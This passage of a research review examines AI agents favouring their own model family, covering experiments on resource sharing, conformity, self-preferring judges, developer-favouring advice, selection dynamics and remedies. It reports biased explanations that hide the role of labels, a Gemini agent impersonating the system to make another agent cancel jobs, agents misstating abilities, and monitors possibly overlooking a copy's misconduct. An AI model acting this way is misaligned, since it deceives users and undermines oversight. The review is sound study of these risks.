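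When Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, the groups still split, this time by colour. In Exclusion with 12 agents from families of equal size, the score was 0.67 when each family had its own colour and 0.75 when the colours were shuffled. In the shuffled version, the overlap with the true families was −0.01.

On average, groups with true labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text than groups without labels, and they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for unlabelled groups. The success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was too hard for almost every group. In that task, 8 of 100 unlabelled runs succeeded and no labelled run did.

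The voting rule explains part of this loss. In a group of nine, a leader needs seven votes. If the group consists of three families of three, any two families have only six votes between them, so when agents vote by family, nobody is elected until all three families support the same candidate. A lower threshold might have reduced the harm from labels. Labels also made groups about 10% less likely to answer correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the elected leader's answer counted as the group's.

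This is strong evidence that labels can divide a group, but weaker evidence that agents prefer to help their own family. Leader Election is a coordination game in which agents must agree on a candidate, and labels are one of the few visible differences between candidates. Agents could therefore vote by label just to coordinate. Voting this way also requires no sacrifice, unlike helping in the donation game. The models were also fairly small, and Del Giudice and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude.

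The agents in these games choose whom to message, so the experiments come close to testing whether agents sort themselves by family. Researchers have also put language models into versions of Schelling's segregation model, but not to test for sorting by family. The groups in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) are red and blue, as in the original model. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), all the agents in a simulation are alike.

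### Help for partners from the same family

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested larger commercial models in more realistic work. All three are affiliated with Anthropic, which develops Claude, or with its fellowship programme. They gave Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 seven kinds of task in which another model could benefit from their consideration. In one task, the model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a second agent can't proceed unless the model gives up some places. In another, a reviewer insults an agent that works under the model, and the researchers record whether the model comforts it.

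Claude and Gemini treated partners from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse. The difference in treatment between own-family and other-family partners averaged at most 13 percentage points across the settings, but it could be much larger in a single setting, where one model's treatment of different partners varied by up to 75 points.

Even the models that favoured their own family did so unevenly across settings. Claude showed bias in five of the seven settings but almost none when it managed another agent or met a struggling peer. In one of the five, where Claude monitored conversations, the bias did not appear again when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's bias came mainly from the two settings where Claude showed almost none.

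Cassel and colleagues varied the partner's label and the real model independently in a resource-sharing task, to separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour. Claude shared in 51% of cases when its partner was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when its partner was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a clear effect, but the real model did not. This is hard to explain by a belief that Claude partners were more capable, because Claude rated the capability of both models at about 75 out of 100.

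Claude's explanations rarely mentioned the partner's identity. Claude usually described sharing as efficient when the partner was labelled Claude, but in otherwise identical situations with other labels, it usually said that it needed to focus on its own task. A user who read only these explanations would not learn that the label had made the difference.

The results for Gemini and Grok are harder to interpret because, on average, the five models treated Gemini partners best and Grok partners worst. Gemini may therefore have treated Gemini partners well, and Grok may have treated Grok partners poorly, partly for the same reasons that other models did. A model shows a bias towards its own family only if it treats that family better than other models do.

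Cassel and colleagues also stress that they measured behaviour, not concern. A model might help because it imitates human manners or because it assumes its partner shares its goals. Each test involved only one partner at a time, so the tests did not show what a model does when it has to choose between families.

### Wrong answers from insiders and outsiders

Favouritism can also affect whom an agent believes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a classic conformity experiment for 12 open-weight models. A model answered a question after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often it switched from its own answer to theirs.

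| Who the seven peers were | Same group as the model (%) | Different group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Model families | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Groups called Blue and Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |

The increase in conformity for the model's own family was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models conformed more. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was an outlier that conformed less under every label, and without it the increase was significant. The fall in conformity for another family was clearer. The other family was always GPT, so the fall could reflect distrust of outsiders or distrust of GPT in particular. But the meaningless colours reduced conformity even more, which suggests that GPT's reputation was not the main reason.

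In this experiment, distrust of outsiders made the models more accurate because the peers were always wrong. The same distrust would be harmful if the outsiders were right. A version with one additional peer, who gave the correct answer, provides some evidence of this. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding a correct peer from the other group made models more likely to follow the majority. Averaged over the three kinds of group, they did so 21.4% of the time with the correct peer and 16.7% without.

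Reasoning step by step before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity to peers with no group label fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and it did not change significantly when the majority came from the model's own family or from another family. Small effects remained for the colour groups, and a correct peer from the model's own group still helped it resist a wrong majority from another group.

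In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found stronger favouritism when groups were based on assigned characters. They told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B to act as particular characters, such as a software engineer, and showed them answers from one similar and one dissimilar character. When both peers answered demanding questions wrongly, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's answer more often than the other's. The gap grew from 4 percentage points when the two peers were about equally similar to GPT-4o's character to 21 points when one was almost identical and the other unrelated.

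Where the difference was largest, GPT-4o answered 87% of questions correctly when the similar peer was right, but only 58% when the dissimilar peer was right. It scored 53% when both peers were wrong, so a correct dissimilar peer raised its accuracy by only 5 percentage points. Hiding the peers' descriptions brought the bias close to zero, and a simple instruction to ignore identity reduced it more than either of two longer reasoning procedures did.

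These results don't show that the models favour their own family, since the groups consisted of invented characters. The models may also just have been role-playing. If a model has to answer as a software engineer, the opinion of a nearly identical engineer is some evidence of what its character would say.

### When giving costs something

In most of these tests, an agent gives up nothing by favouring its own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) examined how much that matters, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. The groups had arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold and did not correspond to model families. Eight agents in two groups played ten rounds in which each divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Each agent then made a series of separate test decisions.

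Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus those it gave to the outsider. The agent had to give away all ten points in one version of the test, but in the other it could keep some, so giving left it with fewer points. The table shows how much the label alone added to favouritism, and how much ten rounds of play added further.

| Model | Label, giving free | Label, giving costly | Ten rounds of play, giving costly |
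|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

For the 12 OpenAI models that reacted strongly to a bare label when giving was free, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep points. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unequally. The bias shrank less as a share of the points given away. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and gave its own group about 2.6 more than the outsider, which is roughly 43% of what it gave away, compared with 62% when giving was free.

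When giving reduced an agent's own payoff, what the agents had seen in earlier rounds mattered more than the label. Ten rounds of play raised favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect extended to strangers who had a group's label but had never played.

Chen then replaced the real rounds with invented records to find out what the agents had learned from the real ones. In one record, each group favoured its own members. In another, the agent's group favoured the other group. In a third, each group again favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's group was stingy towards the agent and one outsider was generous to it. The table shows the agents' favouritism after each record.

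| Model | Groups favour themselves | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Every model favoured the other group after seeing its own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they had observed. The reversal is good evidence for this, because a fixed attachment to one's own group would not produce it. The 11 stronger OpenAI models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

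This conformity also explains why GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly. In groups that had played real rounds, it divided them five and five in 590 of 592 replies. Astra opened every game with an even split, so equal treatment was the only behaviour it could copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in real play, but it hardly copied favouritism towards its own group even when the record showed it.

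Rewording the prompt typically shifts these effects by about 2 points in either direction. On some of the smaller models, rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the effect of earlier rounds. The instructions can also affect whether a model takes part. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that in one version of a similar test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide resources by group in 23.8% of cases. When the researchers gave it a personality to play, refusals fell to about 2%. When it did answer, its favouritism was modest.

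### Cooperation with similar agents

An agent might also cooperate with its own family out of self-interest. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini refused to cooperate at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, and never at 100%.

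The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise refuse. In the donation game, if that probability is s, an agent that reasons this way expects sb − c from helping and nothing from refusing. It therefore helps when

sb > c.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but s measures how well one agent's choice predicts the other's, rather than shared descent. The reasoning is controversial because helping does not cause the partner to help. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner's choice as independent of its own, which makes refusing the better choice at any level of similarity.

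A family label could therefore lead an agent to cooperate because it expects its partner to reason as it does. Such an agent would be no more generous to its own family than to any other partner it expected to reason the same way. Kundu and colleagues cite supporting work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to share their partner's reasoning, not on whether they were the same model.

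### Models as judges and advisers

Companies and researchers also use language models to grade the work of other models, and these graders can favour their own answers even when the answers are unlabelled. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Showing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. *UDA* (2025) found a similar reduction for large models, but smaller models favoured their own answers more when they saw real names.

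*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from four older open-weight families favoured their own family. No model judged its own answers, so a preference for those could not be mistaken for family bias. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, Qwen appeared strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi unbiased. Much of that difference arose because Qwen gave better answers, a problem that also affects the results for Gemini and Grok in the study by Cassel and colleagues. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each showed a bias of 7.6 points, Gemma 8.4 and Llama 3.4.

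Familiar wording seems to account for much of this bias. Judges could more easily predict text from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The order of the answers affected the verdicts more than family did, since swapping two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases. Using a different statistical method, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues did find a bias in Llama, but it was the smallest in their study.

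Judges can therefore favour their own family without labels, although the groups in Leader Election did not split without them. Style may affect the two tasks differently. A judge compares complete answers and may prefer wording or standards like its own, while an agent in Leader Election reads short messages about whom to vote for. Del Giudice and colleagues found that agents' models predicted same-family messages only slightly better than others, and labels did not change this advantage.

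Labels can affect grading too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a file of answers all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, and most of the agents' reports did not reveal that the labels had influenced the grades.

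The same study found that some models favour their developer when they advise people. Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, so the results aren't a fair basis for ranking the developers.

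### Why the findings differ

Chen's results suggest that tests overstate the effect of a label when agents give up nothing by their choices, as when they vote in Leader Election or accept a peer's answer. But this can't explain every label effect, because Claude Opus 4.8 shared scarce resources far more often with partners labelled Claude. Chen found no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, but that model is newer, and its groups had arbitrary names instead of the names of real model families. Either difference could explain the result. Repeating Chen's test, in which agents have to give something up, with real family names on both models would help to show which one does.

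Repeated play may make a small bias larger. Agents in Leader Election and Exclusion see labelled votes round after round. If they copy what members of their group appear to do, as in Chen's experiment, a slight early tendency to vote by label could grow into a split. If this guess is right, the split should be much weaker in the first few rounds than later.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to help mainly when it can find a correct answer. It removed most of the bias in the conformity experiment, where every question had a correct answer. The agents in Leader Election also generated reasoning but still split by label. The election had no right answer, so reasoning could not correct votes based on labels.

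Newer models are not reliably less biased either. GPT-6 Astra and the two newest Claude models split points evenly in real play, but GPT-5.6 Terra showed some of the strongest favouritism in the study. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 did favour their own group, by more than 5 points, after reading a record of groups that favoured their own members. A model that splits points evenly could therefore start favouring its own group in a population where other agents already favour theirs.

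### Favouritism without hostility

None of these experiments shows that models act to harm other families, which in the notation of Böhm and colleagues would mean that γ, the weight on an outsider's payoff, is negative. They suggest at most that γ is smaller than α, the weight on an insider's payoff. An agent that keeps its resources or distrusts an outsider's answer has not given up anything to make the outsider worse off. Even a vote to remove another agent in Exclusion does no harm in this sense, because the removed agent loses nothing and the whole group shares the result.

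Chen came closest to testing hostility by inventing rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. Mistreatment by two members of the agent's own group had a stronger effect. Most models then kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points, and nearly all gave up 3 points to leave the group when they could. The models gave almost nothing to the agents that had mistreated them, but could not take points from those agents.

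Cassel and colleagues cite a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials when resources were scarce, while Claude models mostly shared. This finding concerns attacks in general, not attacks on other model families. A direct test of hostility towards other families would let an agent give up points to reduce its partner's points, and would change only the partner's family label.

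## Whether selection would spread favouritism among rival developers' agents

Some models already favour agents that carry their own model family's name, but this bias will not necessarily become more common. Language-model agents do not reproduce, so people copy them. Users choose a model, developers train its successor, and the companies that run the agents reuse prompts that worked. Favouritism would spread only if these people copied biased agents more often than fair ones.

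### How well the lattice's assumptions fit

| Assumption on the lattice | Deployed AI agents |
|---|---|
| Agents can read one another's tags | Often true, but anyone can write a false family name |
| Behaviour passes on together with the tag | True for copies of one model with the same prompt, less so across prompts and versions |
| Agents with higher payoffs leave more copies | Only as far as users, developers and operators reward those payoffs |
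| Copies meet often | Likely inside a company that runs one family, less so in open markets |
| Helping reduces the helper's own reproduction | Indirectly at most, because the user bears the cost |
| Nobody keeps a record of individuals | Depends on the platform |

Family names are easy to read and fake. Del Giudice and colleagues point out that these names can reach agents through system prompts, agent names or message headers. Agents may also send false messages when they gain from doing so. In Cassel and colleagues' shared-queue task, a Gemini agent pretended to be the system and ordered a Kimi agent to cancel its jobs. The other agents generally recognized such messages as fake, but a false family name is harder to notice than a false command.

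Copies of one model are more alike than siblings because they share the same trained weights, but their instructions can differ. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for group games, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. In one game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time under public-spirited instructions and 8% of the time under selfish ones. If users set the instructions, an agent's model family is a poor guide to whether it will help.

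Helping also disadvantages the helper less directly than in the simulations. An agent that gives up its place in a queue delays its user's work, but its family becomes less common only if the user notices and changes supplier. Language models do respond to such effects on their work. Cassel and colleagues had Claude monitor conversations, and in some of the hostile ones it always intervened when doing so left fewer than three others unreviewed. It intervened less often as that number rose.

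### Who does the copying

Willis and colleagues also simulated users copying each other. Each of 512 users had one of three models and one of the two attitudes. After several games, each user compared earnings with a random other user, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. When agents played in groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents, depending on the game. These populations scored between 4% and 23% on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result for the group) to 100% (the best), while groups of four did much better.

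No model family won in every game. In groups of 64, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents made up 65% of the population in one game and 80% in another, but selfish Claude agents led in the third with 38%.

The agents could not see one another's families, so these results can't show whether favouritism would spread. They do show that users who imitate success may copy selfish instructions along with the model, which would fill a successful family with selfish agents. The simulation also makes switching very easy. A user has a 50% chance of copying someone who earned the same amount, and at most a 73% chance of copying someone who earned more. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of changing supplier, so real users probably switch less often.

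Retraining can change behaviour much faster, because one decision by a developer affects every future copy. El and Zou found that models fine-tuned to win an audience's approval against competitors also behaved more harmfully. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) studied a related feedback loop, in which users choose a system for the quality of its predictions, and learning therefore changes which users it serves. With unlimited data and computing power, learning tended to reinforce the survival of the fittest group of users, but more realistic conditions allowed several groups to coexist. A model retrained mostly on interactions with its own model family might similarly become better at those interactions than at others, without anyone intending it.

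*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on prompts. In each market, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All of them ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with different prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was an altered copy of one used by one of the five most profitable agents.

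Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged agents for the length of their output, even though no rule penalised correct answers. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate, so selection against long output also reduced accuracy. In a control with random replacement, accuracy did not change significantly, and if anything it rose, so rewriting prompts alone can't explain the fall.

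Favouritism could spread or disappear in the same way if it tended to accompany something that customers pay for. But an operator can take a prompt that worked with Claude and run it on Gemini, which separates the behaviour from the family name. On the lattice, favouritism depends on behaviour and colour staying together.

Pilgrim and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the more successful half of each generation survived and gave advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. The experiment had no control condition without selection, so the change might have come from how the models rewrote strategies. It also kept the two model families apart, so it did not test competition between them.

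Researchers disagree about how closely AI development resembles natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond by comparing AI development to domestication, in which people choose the traits they want and may prefer docility. If the comparison holds, favouritism would spread mainly where developers want it or customers tolerate it.

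In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Family favouritism is a much milder problem, but tests could miss it too, because it varies between tasks and is seldom mentioned in models' output. Domestication seems a fair description of how large developers train their models, but operators who copy whichever prompt earned most, without asking why, come closer to blind selection.

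### What each position predicts

On the kin-selection reading, copies of one model should help each other even more readily than relatives on the lattice do. This prediction depends on honest labels. Suppose a share f of the agents that carry a family's name are impostors that never help. When a member of the family helps an agent with that name, the family loses c, and gains b only if the recipient is genuine. The family therefore gains on average when

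(1 − f)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is advantageous until two thirds of the agents with the family's name are impostors. That is a wide margin, but the share of impostors would not stay fixed, because they receive help without giving any and can easily copy the name. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents that revised their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Agents might similarly misstate their family to gain help.

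Hammond and Axelrod's position also implies that family names should matter most when helping requires a large sacrifice. This prediction concerns the long-run effect of selection, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a bare label had less influence on present models when they lost something by giving.

The mobility result favours judging individuals, provided that agents meet again and can remember what happened. Many platforms could keep records of past encounters, and current models seem able to use them. Chen told agents that a member of their group had cheated. Of the 15 OpenAI models, 14 then gave the cheater nothing, and 14 changed their treatment of the group's other members by less than one point out of ten. If platforms keep such records, one agent's misconduct need not damage the reputation of its whole family.

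The war model requires the winning group to take over the losers' share, and the nearest equivalent for developers' agents is market share. If one family sabotages another, and the remaining families are equally likely to win each customer the victim loses, the saboteur's gain depends on how many families there are. With two families, the saboteur gains all of those customers. With five, it gains a quarter, and the three bystanders gain the rest without taking any risk. Hostility is therefore more likely to benefit the saboteur in a market with very few families, and less likely to do so if disappointed customers stop using agents altogether.

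In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that competitive training could select for traits such as spite towards out-groups. This could happen, for example, if developers choose systems by their performance relative to others, which is also how selection works in Konrad and Morath's contests. (Lewis Hammond, the lead author, is not the Ross Hammond who built the lattice model with Axelrod.)

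According to the fourth position, selection should work against favouritism wherever refusing outsiders later hurts the agent that refused them. An agent that buys supplies for a company has to deal with whichever seller offers the best terms, and its user may replace it if it turns down good offers. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent gives less credit to customers represented by GPT agents than to those represented by Claude agents. This would be unfair to the customers, and the lender could also lose some reliable borrowers.

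### Two families and a few firms

A small invented example shows how much depends on who makes the decision. Two families play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and 80% of each agent's meetings are with its own family. All agents help their own family. Each developer decides whether its agents also help the other family. The average payoffs per meeting are:

| | B helps both families | B helps only its own |
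|---|---|---|
| A helps both families | A 2.0, B 2.0 | A 1.4, B 2.2 |
| A helps only its own | A 2.2, B 1.4 | A 1.6, B 1.6 |

Meetings within a family always contribute 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If A refuses to help B's agents while B keeps helping A's, A gains another 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and B loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

If users copy whichever family earns more, favouritism spreads, because the family that refuses outsiders earns 0.8 more than the other. But once both families refuse, each earns 1.6 instead of 2. Lewis Hammond and colleagues would call this conflict. They use the term for any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could be improved for somebody without harming anybody, whether or not one agent attacks another.

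Users also have a reason to undermine their own family's policy. When both families help only their own, a user who secretly tells one agent to refuse everyone raises that agent's average payoff from 1.6 to 2.4, because it still receives help in 80% of its meetings. Egoists in the model exploit ethnocentric agents of their own colour in the same way. A developer can limit this problem by training the policy into every copy, which no agent on the lattice can do for its descendants.

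When developers set the policy for a whole family, the game is no longer between strangers who meet once. It is a repeated game among a few firms, each of which can respond to what the others did. Suppose B permanently stops helping A's agents one round after A stops helping B's, and each round has a probability w of leading to another. By refusing, A gains 0.2 in the first round and loses 0.4 in every later one. A therefore does better to keep helping when

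wb > c,

which here means a w above one third. The share of meetings between families cancels out, since it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same dependence on the future in an evolutionary tournament. According to the paper, reciprocal strategies can thrive when a match has a 10% chance of ending at each step, while a 75% chance makes it almost a one-shot game, in which cooperation collapses.

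A slow response weakens reciprocity. If B needs k rounds to react, the condition becomes wᵏb > c. With w = 0.9, cooperation survives a delay of ten rounds but not eleven. A developer could take some time to detect favouritism, because an agent can always say it was concentrating on its own task.

Cooperation between a few firms can also harm everyone else. Lewis Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as, roughly, secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. They cite German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28% in two-seller markets after the sellers adopted adaptive pricing algorithms. Agents from rival developers could likewise learn not to undercut each other. Favouritism adds a risk of collusion within a family, since a model monitoring a copy of itself may be more willing to overlook misconduct. The same bias could therefore lead to harmful cooperation within families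 as well as too little cooperation between them.

### Would agents sort themselves by family?

The example fixes the share of meetings within a family at 80%, but agents or their operators may be able to choose partners. If both families help everyone, an agent earns 2 from any meeting and has no reason to prefer partners from its own family. If both help only their own members, it earns 2 within the family and nothing outside it. Favouritism then gives agents a reason to seek partners within their own family, which leaves outsiders fewer chances to show that they are worth dealing with.

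There are other reasons to expect sorting. When a company buys its agents from one developer, copies end up as neighbours without any agent choosing it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same base model may reason about one another more easily. Agents may also stay in groups they are free to leave. Chen offered agents a free change of group 2,304 times. Eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted, and six others accepted at most 10% of the time. They usually explained staying by saying that members of their group had treated them well.

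Users, however, want good results and have little reason to care which family supplies them. AI assistants could make it much easier to compare products and change suppliers, so a family whose agents deal only with each other would risk losing customers quickly. Some companies also have a reason to mix families, since copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. The attachment in Chen's experiments was also shallow, since once agents changed groups, they favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one on 14 of the 15 models.

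Sorting seems more likely inside companies, where purchasing can produce it by accident, than in open markets. But Chen's evidence concerns arbitrary groups, and real families of agents differ in price and ability, which could make sorting more or less likely.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to hide family names. Del Giudice and colleagues propose that agents see only what their partners can do, while the orchestrator, the program that coordinates them, keeps a record of each agent's developer to assign work, find faults and hold someone accountable. This should be easy within one company. Between companies, there may be no orchestrator that everyone trusts, and agents would lose information that sometimes matters, such as whether a second opinion comes from a copy of themselves.

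Hiding group labels also works poorly against favouritism once agents know who belongs to which group. In Chen's tests, favouritism persisted after the labels disappeared because agents recognised individuals from earlier rounds. It fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models when the same individuals appeared under new names.

New names, however, erase the individual records that the mobility result depends on. A permanent pseudonym that doesn't reveal an agent's family would avoid this conflict, provided that other agents never learn the family some other way. Records also expose what users' agents have been doing, and an operator can escape a bad record by launching a new copy under another name. A platform could check identities or charge for new ones, but this would also burden honest newcomers.

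Developers could instead train the bias away. Lewis Hammond and colleagues suggest rewarding cooperation during training, testing agents with many kinds of partner, and removing conflict-prone patterns from the data. In Chen's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 hardly copied favouritism towards its own group, which suggests that a model can resist the bias, although Chen did not establish why.

Training models to cooperate more could weaken safety measures in which one model checks another, because these fail if the two cooperate. Training them to treat all model families equally is safer than training them to be generally helpful, since a monitor can be equally strict with every family. A developer that does this may still be at a disadvantage if a rival's agents favour their own family, so it may need some assurance that the rival will do the same.

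Outside enforcement could provide that assurance. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and developers in a repeated game where safe systems cost more to build. In this model, stronger punishment for unsafe systems makes safe development more attractive. A rule against family favouritism could work similarly, but only if regulators could detect violations.

Willis and colleagues recommend giving agents reputations and ways to communicate, and limiting what they can do. Agents might also set rules for themselves. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes language-model agents that propose norms and vote on them, then use the adopted norm to guide their decisions and punishments. Voting would be risky where one family of agents has a majority, because that family could adopt a norm that favours itself.

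Whichever remedy they choose, developers and operators would need to know whether the bias is growing. Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that assessments cover whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. For favouritism, this would mean repeating the same tests on successive models and prompts and recording which models and prompts operators keep.
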